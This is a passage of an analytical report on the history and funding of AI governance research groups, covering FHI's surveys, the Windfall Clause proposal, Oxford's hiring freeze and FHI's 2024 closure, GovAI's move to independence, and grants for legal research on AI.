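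Researchers in the survey also estimated how likely high-level machine intelligence was to turn out well or badly for humanity. The median probability was 25% for a good outcome, 20% for an extremely good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent of the researchers wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

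Later surveys have updated these numbers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dafoe and colleagues, reports a 50% date of 2060 from a follow-up in late 2019, although its definition also counted machines that could do *almost* every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and a new group of co-authors, reports that the date was still 2060 in the 2022 survey but fell to 2047 in 2023. The 1,580 respondents to the latest survey, which dates from December 2024 and was published in September 2026, gave 2042, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The odd result about jobs has persisted, with a 50% date of 2098 for automating every occupation, 56 years after the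 date for every task. So the change in dates between surveys is more informative than any single date, though it could partly reflect who replies. Only 10% answered the latest invitation, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The group's main survey of the public has a clearer connection to Open Philanthropy. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) acknowledges funding from Good Ventures and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Each respondent considered five problems drawn at random from a list of 13, which included surveillance, biased hiring software and autonomous weapons. Respondents estimated how likely each problem was to affect many people within ten years, and how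 important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully.

On average, respondents rated each of the 13 problems between "somewhat" and "very" important, and 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. They gave the highest ratings to data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation, all of which were in the news at the time. Such answers are hard to interpret. For example, respondents rated an AI failure that kills at least a tenth of humanity as slightly less important than AI that unintentionally acts against its users' values, such as by injuring them. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents discounted the larger disaster because they thought it less likely. If so, polls like this will understate concern about the extreme risks that the agenda was about.

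Americans did not trust many institutions with AI. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop it, and 49% had that much in the US military. Asked about managing AI in the public interest, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. The figure for university researchers offers some support for the idea that a university name makes AI work more credible, though the question was about developing AI rather than advising on it.

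A longer GovAI report on the survey found that 34% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad or extremely bad for humanity, while 26% expected it to be good or extremely good. In MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, Dafoe said that there was no consensus in favor of developing advanced AI and that this could lead to a political backlash. Americans are still wary eight years after the poll. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that they wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

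### Reports on misuse and on China

Two reports from 2018 reached a much wider audience than the agenda. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a 2017 workshop at FHI. Miles Brundage was its lead author, and his co-authors included Garfinkel and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They argued that researchers had paid too little attention to deliberate misuse of AI, surveyed the security threats it could create, and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit them. GovAI says that the Oxford group "incubated and largely prepared" the report and that more than 50 news outlets covered it.

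Bringing specialists together suited a subject with few past cases to study. A workshop can produce a good list of threats, including some that no single specialist would think of. It is less useful for deciding which threats should get funding first, because that depends on how often attackers would try each one and how well existing defenses would work.

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* relied on evidence that was easier to check. He compared China's AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans, and matched its policies to the drivers of AI progress, such as hardware, data and skilled scientists. He also built an index of countries' AI potential and used it to benchmark China. Sandberg credits the report with debunking several common misconceptions about competition between China and the United States. That mattered to the rest of the program, since a government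 that overestimates its rival has more reason to rush. But any such index depends on how its author weights hardware, data and talent, and different weights could produce a different ranking.

Ding continued the work with a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. It was useful to officials and journalists, but the program was formally part of a philosophy faculty, which seems unlikely to have hired anyone for such work.

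### The Windfall Clause

The group's most distinctive institutional proposal was the "windfall clause," a contract committing a company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The company would make this commitment well before it had such profits. Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, including Dafoe, Garfinkel, Flynn and Leung, proposed the clause in a 2020 conference paper to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private companies.

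A schedule for such payments can work like income tax brackets. Under a hypothetical schedule, a company would pay nothing on annual profits up to 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $500 billion would owe nothing, and one with profits of $3 trillion would owe 20% of the $2 trillion above the 1% threshold, or $400 billion.

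A company might sign because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. If it has a one in a thousand chance of ever owing $400 billion, the expected cost is $400 million, before discounting for the delay. It might accept that in return for goodwill from governments, customers and the researchers it wants to hire. Shareholders could complain that the directors are giving away their money, though anyone who invests after the promise is announced does so knowing about it.

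Enforcement is a harder problem. As the windfall becomes more likely, the company has more reason to move profits into a subsidiary or renegotiate. Careful drafting can bind subsidiaries and give named beneficiaries the right to sue, but it is less clear that a court could make a company pay when its profits exceed the budget of the court's country.

Governments could instead tax the profits, which would also bind companies that never signed a contract. But the revenue would go mainly to the countries where the companies are based, while a contract can benefit people anywhere.

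The clause would also lower enmity (*e*) in the race model, because a team that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to fear it. Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster in that model. This only works if the losing teams, or people they care about, are among the beneficiaries and believe that the winner will pay.

### Invitations to speak and changes in policy

Sandberg names eight members of FHI invited to present to the UK parliament, including Bostrom, Dafoe and the philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, before the program began. Dafoe appeared before the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defense, and Brundage contributed a chapter to a study for that parliament. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, an affiliate, traveled to China with a German government delegation on AI.

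An invitation shows that officials considered someone worth hearing, but not that they agreed or did anything afterward. Parliamentary committees hear from many people on both sides of a question.

Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, and the British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly. Several junior researchers worked temporarily in government as technology policy advisers. In 2021 FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and a government minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favorably in a speech. Much of this work concerned catastrophic risk in general, and the pandemic had made officials more receptive to the subject.

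In his history of his own institute, Sandberg does not name any law, regulation or budget that changed because of the AI governance work. He had every reason to include one, so the omission is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that there was no clear case by 2021. Officials rarely say where they got an idea, and a researcher on loan to a ministry may influence a decision without leaving a public trace. The most tangible result that GovAI claims for its research is a new $15 million philanthropic foundation, which resulted from its work on "cooperative AI", the study of how AI systems can help people and machines cooperate.

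## The hiring freeze, the unspent grant and the closure of FHI

FHI was already shrinking when it co-wrote *Future Proof* in 2021. It had money for many more researchers but could not hire them freely, and Oxford closed it in 2024.

Most of what is known comes from two accounts. Sandberg calls his memoir an oral history and warns in its preamble that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He deposited it in Oxford's repository on 12 April 2024, four days before the closure, according to the repository's record. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and other former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). He also sent the university detailed questions, and it replied with the statement it had already released.

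### From three researchers to forty staff

FHI began with three years of funding and three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. According to Sandberg, 60% of its money up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary part of the university that James Martin had funded. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors each provided about 20%.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was worth up to £13.4 million, and Sandberg believes it was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history at the time. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, and was putting desks wherever they would fit. By Ough's account, it had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

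FHI's earlier projects, such as Amlin's on risk in the insurance industry, had led to conventional academic output, but Open Philanthropy asked for little of that. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. So as FHI grew, the faculty had more paperwork to do for an institute whose work it had less reason to value.

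### Why approved money did not become staff

Several things had to happen before a donor's promise put a researcher at a desk, and the faculty controlled most of them.

The money first had to reach an account that FHI could spend from. For one small grant, this step took 308 emails, or about 15 hours of work at three minutes per email. An FHI administrator jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford".

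An appointment panel then had to accept a candidate. Sandberg writes that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and that this sometimes effectively kept it from hiring people from underrepresented groups. The near-ban on senior people from other disciplines was especially awkward for AI governance, although Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017. Successful candidates also had to accept Oxford's pay scale, however large the grant.

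Finally, the contract lasted only two or three years. Sandberg defends this, saying that short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people when dismissing a university employee was practically impossible. He estimates that about 30% were offered an extension.

Short contracts made FHI very vulnerable to a hiring freeze. If an institute has 40 people on contracts of up to three years, extends 30% of them and replaces nobody, it has about 12 people left after three years. An institute with permanent staff would have stopped growing. By June 2022, less than two years after the freeze began, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, partly because GovAI had left.

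Sandberg says that a large part of the 2018 award remained unspent, though he gives no figure. He blames the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and then its freezes. Open Philanthropy had tied part of the award to hiring, so it may never have paid out some of this money.

FHI also had to turn money down. During the first wave of Covid-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and provided analysis for officials in several governments. Ough reports that Kulveit wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for this expansion, but it never happened. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

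### From the freeze to the closure

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, FHI received about £1.3 million in May 2020 to hire future scholars for that program, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. Ough writes that the university imposed the hiring freeze in late 2020. In its closing statement, FHI attributed the freeze to the faculty and said that it also covered fundraising.

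Neither freeze was total. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze, and Open Philanthropy still made its 2021 grant for early-career researchers through the university. Outsiders saw little sign of the freezes. On a web page about its *Research Scholars Programme*, FHI said that it expected to take applications in 2021 but that the timing was more uncertain than usual, "partly because of the ongoing COVID pandemic", and did not give the other reasons.

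GovAI left FHI in 2021, and Cotton-Barratt, who led the scholars program, resigned that August. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies of the institute. In the letter, which Ough has read, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, made little effort to communicate with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom told Ough set FHI back administratively by about a year.

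In 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its own website. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs there and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that June. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

In January 2023, Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email containing racist remarks that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. He published it himself, with an apology. Oxford suspended him during its investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. When they then asked the university about FHI's future, it refused to discuss the matter with anyone but Bostrom, the director. In August, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

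Senior staff had meanwhile been trying to save the institute. They considered hiring a chief executive to run it while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, or leaving the university. None of these plans worked out, and many staff wanted to keep their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April.

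### Competing explanations

FHI's staff mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg writes of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former employee Ough spoke to believed the freezes were meant to throttle FHI's work. Several told him relations worsened when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to be interviewed. Staff also suspected the faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough presents no evidence that it did.

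Sandberg also faults FHI for investing too little in university politics, several times misjudging how other parts of the university would take its messages, and keeping its informal structure after growing too large for it. These admissions deserve more weight than his complaints, because he had nothing to gain by making them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator whom Ough quotes, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

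The offenses Ough describes were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bills. But a faculty office already chasing FHI over such things had little reason to welcome dozens of new appointments. Bostrom's attitude toward university administrators, whose cooperation he needed, can't have helped either. In a tribute to his own administrators that Sandberg reproduces, he contrasts their caliber with that of "typical university administrators".

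These two explanations are compatible. Oxford's rules slowed everyone down, but FHI needed an unusual number of exceptions and had few friends among the people who could grant them.

Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to find friendly people inside the university who can explain the university and the institute to each other, add structure as the group grows, and hire operations staff who understand its purpose. He also argues that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. The 2018 award supports this, since FHI could not spend it all within three years. He still recommends short contracts, but a director who uses them should first make sure nobody outside the group can block renewals or replacements.

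The student newspaper Cherwell reported the closure under the headline *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, quoting Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the institute. The report mentioned Bostrom's email and the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent supporter of effective altruism, but gave no evidence that either had led to the closure. The freeze began about two years before both scandals, so they can't have caused it. They may still have made FHI harder to rescue by giving colleges and departments another reason not to take it in. Bostrom told Ough that he asked the university whether the email had influenced its decision and was told it had not.

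Oxford has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The university told Cherwell that the decision was "difficult" and thanked the research team. It gave no reason in either statement. According to Bostrom, the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this. If Bostrom is right, both sides agree that administration was the bottleneck, though they may disagree about who was at fault.

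Much of this history rests on FHI's testimony alone. Oxford has confirmed the closure, Open Philanthropy's records confirm the grants, and Ough saw the resignation letter. But only people who worked at FHI have described the following:

- the dates and scope of the freezes
- the unspent money
- the obstacles to hiring
- the 308 emails
- the Covid grant that FHI could not accept
- the decision about contracts in late 2023

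These are specific claims that Oxford could have denied when Ough sent his questions, so they are probably broadly accurate. The faculty's motives are much less certain, because nobody who made the decisions has explained them.

### Whether the topic was the problem

Just after the freeze began, the Faculty of Philosophy took on another institute for research on advanced AI, which would be odd if the faculty simply disliked the subject. The Institute for Ethics in AI opened in 2021 with a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, and its *About the Institute* lists safety and governance among its research subjects. Carina Prunkl, one of the first FHI research scholars to finish, went there as a postdoctoral fellow, according to FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*. In its closing statement, FHI lists among its key papers on AI governance a 2021 paper that Prunkl led, on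 making AI researchers describe the broader impact of their work.

So the faculty was willing to house donor-funded work on AI governance, though it may not have been comfortable with everything FHI did. The newer institute describes its work as anchored in philosophy and hopes to do for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics. Most of FHI's staff were not philosophers, and its interests included uploading human minds to computers and spreading life between galaxies.

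Less than a year after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy made a four-year grant to another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Good Ventures dates the grant to March 2025. The initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, FHI's original funder. Sandberg describes the school as working across the divisions between faculties and colleges, and recalls that it pressed its institutes to show how their research could change the world. Ord now works on AI governance there. This suggests that where a center sits within a university can matter more than which university it joins, although the grant is too recent to show whether the school can hire any faster.

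The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics, and its researchers also wrote about risks from AI. In November 2024, Ough cited GPI as a comparable organization that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and called it less zany and more "academically legible" than FHI. Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and graduates of its economics program for aspiring doctoral students went on to universities such as Chicago and MIT.

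But the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. It has given no reason on its website. Some time after February 2023, Open Philanthropy had added $3.1 million for GPI's operating costs, through both Oxford and Effective Ventures. A lack of interest from funders was therefore probably not its main problem, though that support may have ended. GPI's conventional output may have spared it a fight like FHI's, but FHI lasted 12 years longer.

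### Warning signs for a funder

Open Philanthropy could have seen some signs of trouble from its own records, and learned of others by asking FHI or the faculty.

| When | Sign | Where a funder could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Bostrom gave junior staff little guidance, and nobody else led research teams | Open Philanthropy's own write-up |
| July 2018 | Using the full award meant raising spending from about £1 million to £4.5 million a year through the same faculty office | FHI's budget and a conversation with the faculty |
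| November 2018 to January 2021 | Open Philanthropy revised an award that depended partly on hiring five times | Its own files |
| Late 2020 | The hiring freeze began | FHI's staff, with a hint on the scholars program's web page |
| 2021 | GovAI left, and the head of the scholars program resigned | Public news and FHI's staff |
| 2022 | Headcount fell to its 2017 level, and FHI could not update its website | FHI's staff list and website |

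The most useful time to act was before the 2018 award, when a funder could have asked the faculty's administrators how many appointments they could handle in a year and how long recent ones had taken. If they could handle only four, funding twenty positions would not have produced twenty researchers. The funder could then have offered to pay for another administrator in the faculty office, which would also have compensated the faculty for the extra work.

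Open Philanthropy eventually became involved in FHI's dispute with the university. At a date Ough does not give, FHI asked it to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to allow the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. A university has good reason to resist a donor who wants a say in how it runs a department, even when the donor is right. Open Philanthropy could have raised the matter more easily in 2018, before it committed the money, because it could have made the size of its award depend on what the faculty could handle.

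## Moving a center out of the university

GovAI left the University of Oxford in June 2021, while the philosophy faculty's hiring freeze was in force. It then operated as a project of another charity until it became fully independent in 2024.

### From a job offer to a relaunch

Dafoe, GovAI's director, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. When GovAI announced its departure, it explained that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research center depended on his doing so. It decided to become a nonprofit instead.

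GovAI had considered leaving the university before. As a nonprofit, it would have much less administrative work and could take on new activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so leaving would not disrupt their jobs.

GovAI announced its decision before the new organization was ready. It put up a temporary website, invited people with experience in research, events, grantmaking or operations to get in touch, and started forming a board and raising money. Five people from FHI, including Ord and Garfinkel, expected to have prominent roles but first needed the university's approval.

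GovAI's money came mostly from Open Philanthropy, which had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds over $170,000. Open Philanthropy's total matches its two-year grant of December 2021 plus the $450,000 it gave in 2020, while GovAI was still at Oxford.

GovAI was not yet a registered charity, so the December grant went through its fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that takes legal responsibility for a project and accepts donations on its behalf. This let GovAI start work before finishing its own legal paperwork.

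People did not all have to change employers at once either. At its relaunch, GovAI had a core team of ten, counting Dafoe, and 18 affiliates. Garfinkel was acting director while remaining a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. The two organizations had offices in the same Oxford building. GovAI expected to spend about two years trying out activities, and to change or stop any whose value it came to doubt.

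### Leaving the sponsor

GovAI later named Effective Ventures as its sponsor. Effective Ventures' trustees had legal authority over GovAI. GovAI also had its own advisory board and promised to follow that board's recommendations, though they were not binding. Garfinkel managed the organization and approved major decisions, except those reserved for the trustees or the advisory board.

According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI eventually set up a tax-exempt American charity, which controls a nonprofit company in Britain. The advisory board became the charity's board of directors. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left the board. GovAI vetted dozens of candidates to replace them, and the board invited Jeffrey Ding, who had written the Oxford group's report on China, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator.

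The other three directors are Ord, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Ord works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Toner at CSET, both of which Open Philanthropy has also funded. With two of its five members working for other grantees, the board may find it awkward to quarrel with Open Philanthropy, though this doesn't mean that the funder controls GovAI. Two of the British company's three directors are GovAI employees, so most of the outside oversight has to come from the American board.

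GovAI reports that the change did not disrupt its programs, but it had to take over the administrative work that Effective Ventures had been doing. This was one reason its operations team more than doubled in 2024. A center that leaves a university with a sponsor's help can postpone the expense of running its own administration but should still budget for it.

### Two explanations for leaving

Sandberg gives a different reason for the 2021 exit, writing twice that GovAI left to escape bureaucratic restrictions. In one place he blames the administration of the philosophy faculty. He doesn't mention the DeepMind job, and GovAI's announcement doesn't mention the hiring freeze.

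The two accounts are mostly compatible. The announcement explains why GovAI left in 2021, and Sandberg explains why it might have wanted to leave anyway. GovAI's statements support some of what he says. It listed lower administrative overhead among the benefits of a nonprofit, and after leaving it said it had become more flexible in hiring, fundraising and running programs.

Each account also omits things its author had reason to omit. GovAI was still waiting for Oxford to approve its staff's new roles, so it had good reason not to complain about the faculty in public. Sandberg was writing in 2024, as the faculty closed his institute, and it helped his case to say that the institute's best-known offshoot had left to escape the same bureaucracy.

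GovAI and Sandberg differ on whether GovAI would have left Oxford without the job offer. GovAI says it was responding to Oxford's decision about Dafoe, while Sandberg's account implies that the restrictions were reason enough to leave. GovAI's account is better evidence on this point because it dates from the time of the decision and describes a specific refusal. The restrictions may still have prevented GovAI from staying and replacing Dafoe with another senior political scientist. Sandberg says such appointments were nearly impossible even without a freeze.

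### A DeepMind employee at the head of GovAI

GovAI announced that Dafoe would continue as a co-leader. One reader publicly objected that this was a severe conflict of interest. Regulation can affect Alphabet's share price, and GovAI's research agenda included the question of which legal tools a state could use to control AI companies. The critic wanted to know how a DeepMind employee's role would influence that research, including GovAI's choices about what not to do.

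The critic had also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximize its share price, but later withdrew this. The objection doesn't depend on that claim, because people have ordinary reasons, such as pay and loyalty, not to harm their employer. The critic also worried that even if GovAI took no money from AI companies now, the hope of getting some later could influence its work, so they wanted a policy against such funding in the future as well.

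GovAI answered that it would keep studying regulation, though in its policy work it had rarely judged whether there should be more or less of it. It hoped to form a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. It also planned to name other leaders alongside Dafoe, and to keep people with a clear conflict of interest out of related decisions, such as those about a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behave.

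Under the rules GovAI then published, staff and affiliates should stay out of any decision in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. If the conflict is strong, they should also keep their opinions to themselves. Dafoe would presumably be unable to approve the ranking or comment on DeepMind's place in it.

GovAI also refuses donations that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. It does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organizations, but it could change this later, so the policy is less than the critic asked for. The rules describe the advisory board as representing academia, philanthropy and the policy community. They do not mention industry, although Dafoe sat on the board until 2024 while working for DeepMind.

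The original objection was about a co-leader, and changing Dafoe's job probably did more than the rules to address it. By the relaunch, Garfinkel was in charge and Dafoe was president, advising the organization and collaborating on research. This change met much of the objection. Dafoe's formal say in how GovAI is run ended when he left the board in 2024.

Recusal doesn't help when researchers avoid a subject because it might embarrass a colleague, since there is no decision to recuse anyone from. GovAI's publications are somewhat reassuring on this point. In 2024 its researchers designed a rubric for grading AI companies' safety policies. In 2025 they raised concerns about policies that let a company relax its precautions because of what its competitors have released. GovAI has also published a good deal on regulation.

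But GovAI remains close to the companies it studies. It gives some of them feedback on their safety policies, and some of its alumni go to work for them. A researcher who hopes to work at DeepMind has a reason to soften criticism of it, and GovAI has not specified in its rules whether that counts as a conflict of interest.

### Growth after Oxford

The table uses figures from GovAI's report for 2024 and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A dash means neither report gives a figure. The number of fellows in 2023 follows from GovAI's statement that 36 was an increase of 50%.

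| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at year's end | about 20 | 30 | 40 | — |
| Expenses | — | $6.07 million | $11.9 million | — |
| Three-month fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 | about 100 |
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 | — |
| One-year research scholars | — | 14 | 15 | 18 to 20 |

Counting visiting positions such as the research scholars, GovAI had as many staff at the end of 2025 as all of FHI had at its peak. FHI had meanwhile shrunk and closed, and the freeze could well have made GovAI shrink and close too if it had stayed in the university.

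Independence can't explain all of this growth. Applications for the fellowships rose 14-fold between 2023 and 2024, when GovAI had been out of Oxford for more than two years. Interest in AI was rising everywhere, and leaving the university allowed GovAI to hire in response.

GovAI's spending nearly doubled in 2025, while its staff grew by a third. Spending grew faster partly because GovAI moved into a new London office that April. Rent, equipment and other facilities took about 10% of the budget in 2024 (roughly $0.6 million) and 20% in 2025 (roughly $2.4 million). Part of the 2025 amount was the one-time cost of fitting out the office.

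In his introduction to the 2025 report, Garfinkel gives the number of fellows as 74 instead of 81. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the report calls it a 125% increase on the 36 fellows of 2024, which works out to 81. The 2025 fellows included GovAI's first group in Washington, DC.

About 60% of former GovAI fellows have a long-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These results are weak evidence of the program's effect, because GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2024 and 2025, and people who pass such a selective process would often have done well without the fellowship.

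Research output also grew. The Oxford program had claimed more than ten outputs for 2018. GovAI lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025, plus eight shorter pieces. Many had coauthors from outside GovAI, and one paper on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other had 44 authors. In its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), GovAI called 2023 its most productive year yet, and it said much the same of 2024 and 2025.

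GovAI's research subjects have become more practical. Its researchers have studied whether data centers are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States (the total costs are similar) and how American officials could measure AI's effects on jobs. In one study, they estimated how much AI could increase the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. If AI enabled an additional 10% of all science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual risk might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The researchers consider these numbers very uncertain. A philosophy faculty would have had trouble judging any of this work for an appointment or promotion.

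Garfinkel, now executive director, has led GovAI since the relaunch. He planned to expand the 17-person research team by 25% to 50% in 2026 and to open an office in Washington. In 2026 GovAI also advertised for someone to manage its London fellowships. According to the advertisement, *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, GovAI runs two of them a year and has staff in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

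### How much of the money is Open Philanthropy's

While GovAI was under Effective Ventures, it said that most of its funding until then had come from Open Philanthropy. Its two latest annual reports list its expenses but not its income, so Open Philanthropy's current share has to be estimated from grants.

The funder's pages show $3,241,613 in grants for 2025, but two unconfirmed February entries on Longterm Wiki would nearly double that. The funder's total is safer, but it is a minimum because it leaves out the May 2025 support that Good Ventures mentions without an amount. One of the Longterm Wiki entries could be that grant under the wrong date.

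Two years give a better estimate than one because GovAI often receives grants well before it spends them. The funder's pages show $6.1 million in new grants for 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 the funder also added $1.5 million to its 2023 grant, doubling it to $3 million, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*. These total $7.6 million, or about 43% of the $18 million that GovAI spent in those two years. Adding all of Longterm Wiki's unconfirmed grants, including $600,000 from November 2024, would bring the total to about $11.2 million, or a little over 60%. Open Philanthropy may therefore no longer provide most of GovAI's money, but GovAI would still have to shrink a great deal without it.

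GovAI has tried to find other donors. In 2024 it received large donations from Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors. It acknowledged relying on fairly few donors and planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025.

### What GovAI had to replace

Losing its status as an Oxford research center did GovAI no visible harm. Applications for its fellowships kept rising, and its research director, Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. GovAI may have benefited from the reputation it had built at Oxford, which a new nonprofit would not have. By 2025 it had also moved from Oxford to London, for the larger pool of candidates and to be closer to policymakers and other organizations.

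Doctoral students are harder to replace, because a nonprofit can't award degrees. FHI could draw on its scholarship holders for years at a time. GovAI's closest equivalent is the research scholars program, which lasts one year. Some scholars stay on as research fellows, as three did in 2025, but the program suits short policy papers better than doctorate-length projects.

GovAI's announcements of the move and the relaunch don't mention library access. Anyone who kept a university post would still have had it, which is one advantage of leaving gradually. Both annual reports list visas among staff costs, so GovAI now pays for them itself, but neither report gives a separate amount.

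Administrative support was the largest thing GovAI had to replace after leaving the university. It had its accounts audited for the first time in 2025 and has hired recruiters, executive assistants, an office manager and a general counsel. It expects this larger team to be able to support up to 30 more staff and over 100 fellows a year.

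## Building capacity for legal research

The Legal Priorities Project, a nonprofit that later became LawAI, announced three open positions in early 2022 but made only one hire. Many applicants were highly qualified, but most were new to the risks it wanted them to study. The organization called the shortage of senior legal researchers its main bottleneck.

To close this gap, Open Philanthropy has funded fellows working under established professors, a university lab, an organization that promotes the subject among legal academics, and an independent institute. It has also made a very small grant for one professor's own research.

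### Working through law professors

Edward Parson and Richard Re's program at UCLA fits the way American law schools recruit. People who want to teach law often spend two or three years as fellows, write an article or two, and then apply for permanent posts around the country. So the program's most lasting result would probably be professors at other schools, who might write about AI for decades.

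Open Philanthropy's page on the grant describes only the plan for the three-year program, which would have ended by about 2020, and lists no fellows or papers. Helen Toner, who investigated the grant, later joined CSET and the board of GovAI. To judge the program, a funder would have to find out where the fellows went next and whether they still work on AI.

Noam Kolt's lab at Hebrew University received $2,725,000, nearly 1.8 times as much as UCLA. Kolt has posts in both the law faculty and the school of computer science, which should make it easier to hire people from either field. Good Ventures says the lab studies AI governance and "legal alignment", which broadly means using law to guide how AI systems behave. This work needs both legal and technical expertise to determine what a rule requires and whether a model can reliably follow it.

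The grant was made only in June 2025, so it is too early to judge the lab by its published legal scholarship. Kolt had already been a research affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project since 2022. Like the UCLA program, his lab may not survive a professor's departure.

Paying a professor who already wants to do the research is much cheaper. Good Ventures lists a grant of $19,783 to Touro for Gabriel Weil's legal research on AI governance. Touro already paid his salary. The Hebrew University grant would cover 137 grants of this size, but a funder could not have found 137 law professors with a serious interest in advanced AI, and small grants do little to interest more professors in the subject.

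### Recruiting newcomers

The Vista Institute for AI Policy tries to enlarge that group. It received $846,265 from Open Philanthropy, about three times the total of the funder's known grants to LawAI. The case for such work is that a professor who starts teaching AI law reaches a new class of students every year. The results are hard to measure because a professor who attends a workshop and later writes about AI might have written about it anyway.

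The Legal Priorities Project held its first Summer Institute, a one-week program, in Oxford in 2022. It drew 473 applicants, of whom 42% came from the world's top 20 law schools and 85% had little or no exposure to longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a major moral priority. The organizers admitted 35. Four months later, one participant reported having started a working group on law and AI, and another reported having turned down a job at a corporate law firm to look for policy work. The organizers chose which answers to publish, so these examples don't show how common such outcomes were.

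A conference that June with the University of Hamburg had 30 participants. One group used feedback from the conference to revise a paper on human rights and AI safety, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* then accepted. Amal Sethi of Hamburg, who co-hosted the conference, had discovered the subject as a Legal Priorities Project summer fellow the year before.

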